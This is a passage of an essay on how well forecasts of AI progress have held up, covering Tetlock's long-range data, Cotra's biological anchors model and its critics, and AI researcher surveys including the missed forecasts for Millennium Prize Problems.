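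The post models forecasting skill at a distance of *h* years as e^(−*kh*), where *k* is the rate at which skill fades, and argues for measuring *k* instead of assuming it. Tetlock's data allow a crude estimate. His reply to commentators gives each group a score for telling events from non-events, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Between 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the border forecasters' score fell from 0.86 to 0.75 and the nuclear specialists' from 0.98 to 0.97. If skill is measured as the score minus 0.5, it faded by about 1.8% a year on borders and 0.1% a year on nuclear weapons.

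Two points are too few to establish how skill declines over time, and at the nuclear rate specialists would keep half their skill for more than six centuries, which is not credible. But the rates differ by a factor of about 17, which is evidence against any general rule that foresight ends after a fixed period, such as five years.

Other evidence also extends only about 25 years ahead. Lunsford and West's statistical models gave well-calibrated ranges for economic quantities, and they conclude that such calibration is possible up to 25 years ahead but not 50. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, says that accurate and non-obvious predictions more than a century ahead are very hard to find. Forecasts of AI in the 2030s and 2040s are within the time range that has been tested, but the tested forecasts were about other subjects.

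### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon make far more forecasts than people do. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, reported that AI models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably caught up. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a summer tournament on Metaculus.

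De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, thinks their main advantage is speed. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can therefore rely on base rates and detailed analysis where a person would have to use judgement. He also reports that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

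It is unknown how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Conditional questions are about how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

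AI forecasters are also untested on long-range questions. They reached their current level of skill in 2026, so none of their ten-year forecasts since then can be scored yet. Researchers can't test them on Tetlock's questions from 1997 instead, because the models' recent training text contains the answers, such as which countries built nuclear weapons.

Because history happens only once, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. They replay it many times from the same point to see how often each outcome occurs. Tetlock and his colleagues called for simulations of this sort in 2023, because nobody can know whether the real risk of nuclear war after 1997 was high or tiny. A game can show whether an AI understands probability over long stretches of play, but its designers fixed the list of possible inventions in advance.

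A closer test would use a model trained only on old text. If its training data included nothing written after 1990, researchers could ask it to forecast the next 30 years of mobile phones, solar panels and gene sequencing, and score the answers the same day. They would have to choose questions without favoring technologies they know succeeded, and there may not be enough old text to train a strong model.

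## Dating human-level AI from computing power

No one has built a human-level AI yet, so forecasters have no past example to base a timeline on. Many rely instead on something they can measure, usually computing power. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, or how much it took to produce one, and project how much computation people will be able to afford in each future year. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the estimate.

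The method appeals to people who trust trends, because the price of computing has been falling for longer than almost any other price. The brain also shows that general intelligence needs only a finite amount of computation. But we can't work out from either fact how much computation people will need to build human-level AI with what they know at the time.

### Dates from the speed of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computation the retina does, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the brain, and scaled that up to about 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain. He extended a graph of computer speeds and expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges in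 *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Human-level AI had still not arrived by 2022, when the fastest machine was about 100,000 times faster than Moravec's estimate for the brain.

In 1998 Moravec raised the estimate to about 10¹⁴ instructions a second and predicted that cheap computers would have that power in the 2020s. This prediction was about right too, since a high-end graphics card for a home computer now does roughly that many calculations a second.

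In 2001, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Since 1999 he has predicted that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, forecast at about that time that human-level AI would arrive around 2028, partly because of the growth of computing power. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of a minimal form of artificial general intelligence before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Few long-range forecasts look this good after 16 years. But people remember Legg's forecast because its date still looks plausible. Moravec reasoned in much the same way and was wrong, so a fair assessment of the method has to count both forecasts.

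### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked from about May 2019 to July 2020 on a report about when human-level AI would arrive. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the answer mattered because Open Philanthropy probably held most of the money in AI safety. Cotra released the report in September 2020 in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

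Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a mind with the methods of 2020, whereas Moravec had asked how much it takes to run one. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. It takes far more computation than using the finished model once. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

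Cotra made six estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures here are from Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from examples up to 17 minutes long | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
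| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples up to 12 days long | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples up to 32 years long | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

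Summaries of the report differ on whether the short horizon got 15% and the long horizon 20%, or the reverse. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second by the billion or so seconds in 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm. That comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the hundreds of millions of years since neurons appeared.

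Cotra's forecast gives most of its weight to the neural network anchors. They assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain in each "subjective second", which for reading is the time a person takes to read three or four words. Cotra estimated how many parameters such a model would have if it resembled the networks of 2020, and how many examples it would need to learn from. Cotra thought the largest source of uncertainty in the report was the effective horizon length, meaning how long each example would have to be. Feedback on finishing a sentence comes almost at once, but feedback on running a research project might take months.

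The other half of the model forecasts how much computation people can afford. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected the budget for the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

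The combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra thought the early probabilities were too high, because the model left out obstacles such as regulation, and the late ones too low, because researchers would probably find other routes by then. A participant in the forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Cotra's was the only one of three Open Philanthropy reports with a median about 30 years away. A report that reasoned mainly from how long researchers had been trying to build AI gave a much later date, and a subsequent report on how quickly AI would take off gave a much earlier date.

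In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason she gives in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* is that she now thought an AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the other abilities. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do almost any job a remote worker can do. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

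### How far one input moves the date

A simplified version of the model shows which inputs matter. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's anchors. That is 10¹² times what GPT-3 took, or twelve factors of ten. One doubling is 0.301 of a factor of ten, so with prices and algorithms improving twofold every 2.5 years and budgets doubling every two, the wait is

12 ÷ (0.301/2.5 + 0.301/2.5 + 0.301/2) ≈ 31 years

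Counting from 2020, that gives 2051, a year before Cotra's median. The calculation leaves out the burst of spending Cotra expected before 2025 and her limits on each trend, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows the effect of changing a single input, which in this table is the speed of algorithmic progress.

| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | Yearly growth in effective computation | Date |
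|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 2.3-fold | 2054 |
| 2.5 years | 2.5-fold | 2051 |
| 16 months | 3.1-fold | 2044 |
| 1 year | 3.7-fold | 2041 |
| 7.6 months | 5.6-fold | 2036 |

Cotra's range for this input covers the top two rows. The table spans 18 years, and nothing else in the model has changed.

Even a large error in the estimate of the computation needed moves the forecast date fairly little. At Cotra's growth rates, a tenfold error shifts the date by only about two and a half years, which is how much her mistake about 2020 prices changed it. But her lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, so the same calculation gives 2033 for the first and 2066 for the second. The limits she places on each trend would make the evolution date later still.

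Dan Luu's complaint about false precision applies to this model. He says its output ranges from 34% to 88% depending on the value of one variable, which is a guess. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If it does continue, there will eventually be enough computing power for almost any method, however inefficient.

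One answer to Luu is that a model with explicit guesses is easier to correct than an expert's hunch. Readers of the report could change any input and see the result, and some did. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, assumed that algorithms halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also assumed that an AI would need about a third as much computation as a brain, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times as much as a brain. At Cotra's rates, the second change brings the forecast date forward by less than four years. A 34% probability would also be high for a change as large as the industrial revolution. But Luu's criticism still applies to anyone who quotes only the median, because a reader who sees "2052" cannot tell that a different guess would have given 2036.

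Hobbhahn also identified a technical fault that made this worse. Cotra's model used single numbers for the rates of progress instead of ranges, so it included wide uncertainty about how much computation AI would need but almost none about how quickly people would get it. As a result, the model gave too little probability to early dates.

### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky's essay is a series of mostly imagined conversations with people who have used biology to predict when AI will arrive, starting with Moravec. It includes Yudkowsky's own youthful prediction, from 1999, that a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020.

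In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. They can graph the first, the second is much harder to graph, and they know almost nothing about the third. Not knowing any one of the three is enough to spoil the forecast. Yudkowsky compares Moravec, who could measure the retina but needed a different number, to someone who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

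Yudkowsky also argues that the same method gives absurd results when applied to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is meaningless. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computation comparison more convincing only because they know less about it. In his view, adding evolution's computation to the brain's, as Cotra did, repeats the mistake with a larger number.

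Karnofsky answers on his blog, Cold Takes, that the report sets bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rates Cotra estimated, within a century people will go from being unable to run a brain-sized model to having more computing power than even conservative estimates require. It would be odd if human-level AI did not appear somewhere in that range. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is an unusually crude way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when human-level AI arrives, because any cleverer method would get there sooner.

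This is a good defense of the method but a weaker defense of how people used it. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020, but a forecaster who believes a date is an upper limit should expect the event to come earlier. Open Philanthropy's staff also seem to have treated 30 years as roughly their best guess.

Computation is connected to AI progress in a way that electricity use, such as the brain's 20 watts, is not. Epoch AI notes that many of the techniques behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Larger training runs have also improved models in regular, measurable ways, which researchers call scaling laws. This is a reason to expect better AI from more computation, but not to expect AI to reach human level when it uses as much computation as the brain, so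 Yudkowsky's objection to that step still applies.

### The report six years later

Alexander, who had partly defended the report in a 2022 article, reviewed it again in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics doubted. AI improved because companies built giant data centres and trained larger models, and the gains followed the measurable path she had assumed. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. But Alexander no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and he puts current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

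He blames the algorithm term. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, but the actual figure was about 200%. In the table above, that is the difference between the second row and the last. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm term accounts for about three-quarters of that gap. Most of the rest comes from companies running training for longer, which Cotra's model ignored.

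The figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023. He added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

Cotra had told readers that algorithmic progress was the weakest part of her model. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on them than on any other major component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system. The 2019 system needed 44 times less, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower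 rate because the test was narrow and easy to optimize for, while nobody could optimize directly for a transformative model that did not exist.

That adjustment explains about 30% of the error on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the study's own figure, the simplified model would have given 2044, still much too late by Alexander's estimate. The rest of the error came from the study. Researchers later found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the savings. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, unlike building the best model in the world.

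Several people had noticed the problem. Nostalgebraist mentioned it briefly, and Hobbhahn's faster rate partly corrected it. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked whether efficiency was doubling every year, as more recent data suggested, rather than every 2.5 years. The information needed for at least half of the correction was therefore available four years before the retrospective, but Cotra left the published median unchanged until she revised it for other reasons. She also noted that a large revision would make people think less of her earlier judgement, which could have slowed her down.

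*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted on LessWrong later that month, argues that the model's problems went beyond a single bad parameter. A rough estimate made by multiplying several guesses works only if each guess is within a factor of about two, it says, and nobody had reason to believe the anchors were that accurate. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which had no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander thinks this does no harm because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and removing all but the most plausible one hardly changes the date. The reply compares this to keeping an economist whose growth forecast averages the Second Coming with an alien landing, and argues that absurd extremes are a reason to doubt the process that produced the middle estimate, even if they happen to balance.

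The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right. He expected AI before the 2050s because, if existing methods were too slow, researchers would keep looking for new ones and would probably find one by then. Alexander agrees that this reasoning was in the right direction, but says that deep learning succeeded sooner and no new paradigm has appeared. In the LessWrong reply, the new paradigm is the models that use much more computation when they answer, which arrived in 2024. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the recent improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs. One commenter answered that using more computation to answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for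 long.

Yudkowsky deserves more credit for singling out the growth of knowledge about how to build AI in 2021 as much harder to measure than computing power, because that was the parameter that went wrong. But he overstated the difficulty. Epoch AI has since measured that growth well enough to correct the forecast. He also did not give a probability for each year in the essay, so his accuracy can't be compared with Cotra's.

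Strictly, nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she meant AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, which implies 20% to 30% a year. Alexander scores her date as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, which is a less demanding standard. An AI that can do everything people can do might take years to speed up growth that much, so someone who keeps her definition can still defend a median in the 2040s.

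### Why the anchors are still untested

From Moravec onwards, these forecasters have done well when extrapolating trends. Moravec's date for a 10¹³-operation supercomputer was off by two years, and Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending were close over six years. Trends in computing can still fail. Epoch AI found that a well-known OpenAI analysis had overstated how fast training runs were growing, and that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. But on the whole, the record supports basing forecasts on long, regular trends, and the people who now produce AI timelines have built on this view. Daniel Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's model as a framework, and according to the LessWrong reply, his main change was to replace its biological anchors with his own estimates of how much computation AI would need.

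The record gives much less support for inferring ability from computing power. Moravec made that inference and was wrong. Cotra's version has not yet been tested, and the corrected model's 2030 date does not test it. Alexander notes that the date matches the current mood, but that mood is made up of forecasts, some by people who started from Cotra's model. He is also unsure whether the averaged anchors landed near a sensible figure by design or by luck.

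Even the arrival of human-level AI may not show whether the anchors are a sound basis for forecasting. If effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it will pass the lifetime anchor in about 2025 and the evolution anchor in about 2037. Human-level AI could arrive at almost any time in that period and be close to one of the six anchors.

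## AI researchers' forecasts of their own field

AI researchers' forecasts offer an alternative for anyone who doubts that computing power can be used to date human-level AI. Researchers have been giving dates since the 1950s, and the failure of the first forecasts is still a common reason for disbelieving the latest. On this view, AI researchers have always promised too much, so readers should expect human-level AI later than researchers predict.

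### The pioneers and their critics

Some early forecasts were as overoptimistic as their reputation suggests. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few parts of the human intellect would remain beyond machines. The mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine clever enough to design better machines, which would then take over the rest of science. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

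Other famous quotations look weaker in context. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines the original texts. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs where their advantage over machines would be greatest, including some manual and service work. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was unreliable in other ways, describing the robot Shakey as fit to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

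Not everyone shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on the field's methods that Muehlhauser found largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most early AI papers didn't predict how fast the field would progress, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason than Simon to write about it.

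The first known survey suggests that many researchers expected slow progress. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. The first forecast had failed by 1992 and the second by 2022, so the most common answer was correct. The median answer, 20 to 50 years, was still too early.

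Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. One search for published forecast dates found only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were based on trends in computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against overselling. The field was therefore not always over-hyped. Several prominent people were badly wrong over a period of about 17 years, but for most of the next two decades there were hardly any dated forecasts to discount.

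### Always twenty years away

Another criticism is that forecasts keep placing human-level AI the same number of years away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, who also ran the assessments of Kurzweil, and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, the most common range for both experts and non-experts. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

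In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander thinks this distance is socially convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody asks which current project will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

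The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used, however, are weak evidence of expert opinion in general. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, collected them. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had met on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people who had answered one blogger's questions in 2011 and 2012. If the contractors had known more machine learning researchers, they might have found quite different dates. The collection is still good evidence of what people in those circles said.

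The economist John Quiggin still thinks the pattern holds. His October 2026 post, *The Singularity has been postponed*, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The post mostly reprints his 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil, so it adds little new evidence about dates. But repeated surveys can test the comparison with fusion. If it holds, researchers who answer the same question in different years should always put superhuman AI the same number of years away.

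### Four surveys and one question asked two ways

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys define an expert as someone who has published at one of a set of leading AI venues, which grew from two to six in 2023. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. After answering questions about particular occupations, respondents also estimate when machines could do *every occupation* better and more cheaply.

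Some respondents name the years by which they think an AI milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others give the chance that it will arrive within set numbers of years. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into a single timeline. Both steps need judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median date, every task | Years ahead | Median date, every occupation | Years ahead |
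|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Unlike the forecast date for fusion, the first date has come closer, from 45 years away in the 2016 survey to 24 years away, in 2047, in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of the change in the date itself came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 survey alone could seem to support Quiggin, since 24 years falls inside the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala found, but the earlier surveys show that researchers started from a much longer distance. They changed their minds, but that does not show that 2047 is correct.

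The gap between the answers to the two questions is more troubling than any movement over time. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigns people to versions of its questions at random, so the gap probably comes from the wording or from the questions that came before. Alexander's explanation is that most of these researchers had no settled view. They might have worked on computer vision for years without ever thinking about when machines would do everything, and people who make up an answer on the spot are easily swayed by phrasing. Adamczewski found that the earlier date gets far more publicity than the later one.

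The surveys are often criticized for their low response rates. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is about normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people, and that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, which should not attract people with a particular view. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95% reached the end. The known biases are small. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace calls the dates "rough estimates" and does not claim they are reliable. The problem seems to be the limits of the respondents' knowledge, which a better sample would not fix.

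### Scoring the milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, which people can already check. Alexander scored 32 of these in June 2023, with three judges deciding whether AI had reached each one. The 2016 forecasts looked very accurate, with six milestones coming before the median forecast date and six late or overdue. Researchers had said that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not.

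The scoring is inconsistent, though. Alexander's table for the 2016 forecasts lists AI as matching human transcription of speech in 2022 and as able to turn a video into a 3D scene in 2021, but his table for the 2022 forecasts lists neither as achieved. Without these two, four milestones would be early and six late relative to the 2016 forecasts, a slight lean towards optimism.

On the same milestones, the 2022 researchers forecast poorly. Nine of the milestones had happened by June 2023, all before the median forecast date. Researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that researchers had put four to ten years away. Their median date for a program beating a World Series of Poker champion was 2027, although one had done so in 2019. The order in which they expected the milestones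 to happen had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 researchers were partly lucky. Respondents may habitually give similar numbers of years for each level of difficulty, such as three years for easy milestones, five to ten for moderately hard ones and about fifty for hard ones. In 2016, five to ten years happened to be about right for the moderately hard milestones. In 2022 researchers gave much the same numbers, though those milestones were by then months away. The figures partly fit this explanation. Over the six years, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if researchers had given the same number of years both times, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

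The 2022 forecasts were too slow, but by less than the count of nine milestones early and none late implies. The earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. A fairer test compares how many milestones arrived by then with how many the forecasts implied. If researchers gave each of the 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, about three at most should have arrived, and eight did. But AI had reached some of those eight before the survey began, and a single product accounted for five.

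### The Millennium problems

The largest miss concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one over the next 25 years. In December 2024 Grace surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers on when AI would solve an open problem of that sort. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

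AI researchers had expected to wait about 30 years for AI to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but the first solution took 21 months. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are spread out, followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the problems that people have resolved with substantial help from AI.

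A median date leaves room for an early arrival. A researcher who gave a solution an even chance by 2054, with the same chance each year, would have put that yearly chance at about 2.3% and the chance of a solution by September 2026 at only about 4%. With dozens of milestones on the list, one or two such surprises would be normal, but this was not the survey's only surprise in mathematics. In 2016 the median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. By 2022 researchers had moved that date up to 2037, and AI still reached the milestone about eleven years sooner.

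Later forecasts were only slightly better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, asked when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one, which is an easier target. The median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040 and only 10% by 2027. The 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than an uninformed guess. Superforecasters gave similar odds. The experts also disagreed sharply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

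Todd, a panelist who was more bullish about AI than most of the others, gave the result a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new insight, but the gap turned out to be small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, although one correct bold forecast is little evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

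The miss matters more because sceptics had picked this milestone as a warning sign. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that many computer scientists, himself included, used to say they would start to worry about AI taking over the world when AIs broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. He objects to people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do this and choose a new test that it has yet to pass.

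The sceptics' better reply is that mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof but not most of what people do at work. By late November, Quiggin was more cautious than he had been in October. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he thought the more plausible outcome was that AI would transform coding and mathematics while leaving other fields largely unaffected, but added that "no one can tell for sure". If he is right, an error of nearly 30 years about mathematics does not imply a similar error about when machines will be able to do every task. The 2016 survey gives him some support. Its median forecast was that AI would match the best human laundry folders by mid-2021. AI had still not done so by June 2023, while several milestones in writing and answering questions had come early.

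### Which way to correct

AI researchers' forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so a correction based on one error can make another forecast worse. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Multiplying researchers' waiting times by four to correct for that error would have put the first AI solution to a Millennium problem in about 2144, when their unadjusted forecast had already overestimated the wait about 17-fold. Dividing Simon's ten years by 17 would have put a computer chess champion in 1958.

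These are extreme cases, and there is a more reasonable argument for correcting only by recent errors. The researchers who answered in 2022 and 2024 work in the same field as those who will answer next, on systems of the same general kind, and their largest known errors all came from expecting too little progress. This gives the argument some support, particularly for skills that a computer can test. But most of the dates forecast in those surveys have yet to come, so almost all the errors found so far are milestones that arrived early. The 2016 survey is ten years old, and it has turned out to have errors in both directions.

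Alexander adds that many forecasters already try to allow for their own biases, so readers who correct the result again replace hundreds of considered guesses with one quick guess of their own. This argument is stronger for professional forecasters than for the 2022 respondents, some of whom gave future dates for things that had already happened. Still, no evidence so far shows that readers would choose the right correction.

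The median forecast in 2023 for machines that can do every task was 2047, 24 years ahead. Allowing for an error as large as Simon's, a factor of four, in either direction gives a range from 2029 to 2119. An allowance that large would still have missed the Millennium result. The researchers' own answers cover a similar range, from a 10% chance by 2027 that machines can do every task to a 50% chance by 2116 that they can do every job.

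## Superforecasters and experts on AI progress since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, has put the same questions to AI researchers and superforecasters since 2022. Few superforecasters work on AI, but unlike most AI researchers, they have a forecasting record. Enough of the questions have resolved to compare the two groups' accuracy.

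### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, as well as developments that might precede them. The participants were superforecasters and experts, with 80 people in one group and 89 in the other, but published accounts disagree about which group was larger. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to give the project four months.

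Many of those people probably already worried about AI. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. They also noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger thinks the dropouts make it hard to measure how far people changed their minds, but doubts that they altered the final forecasts much.

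Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

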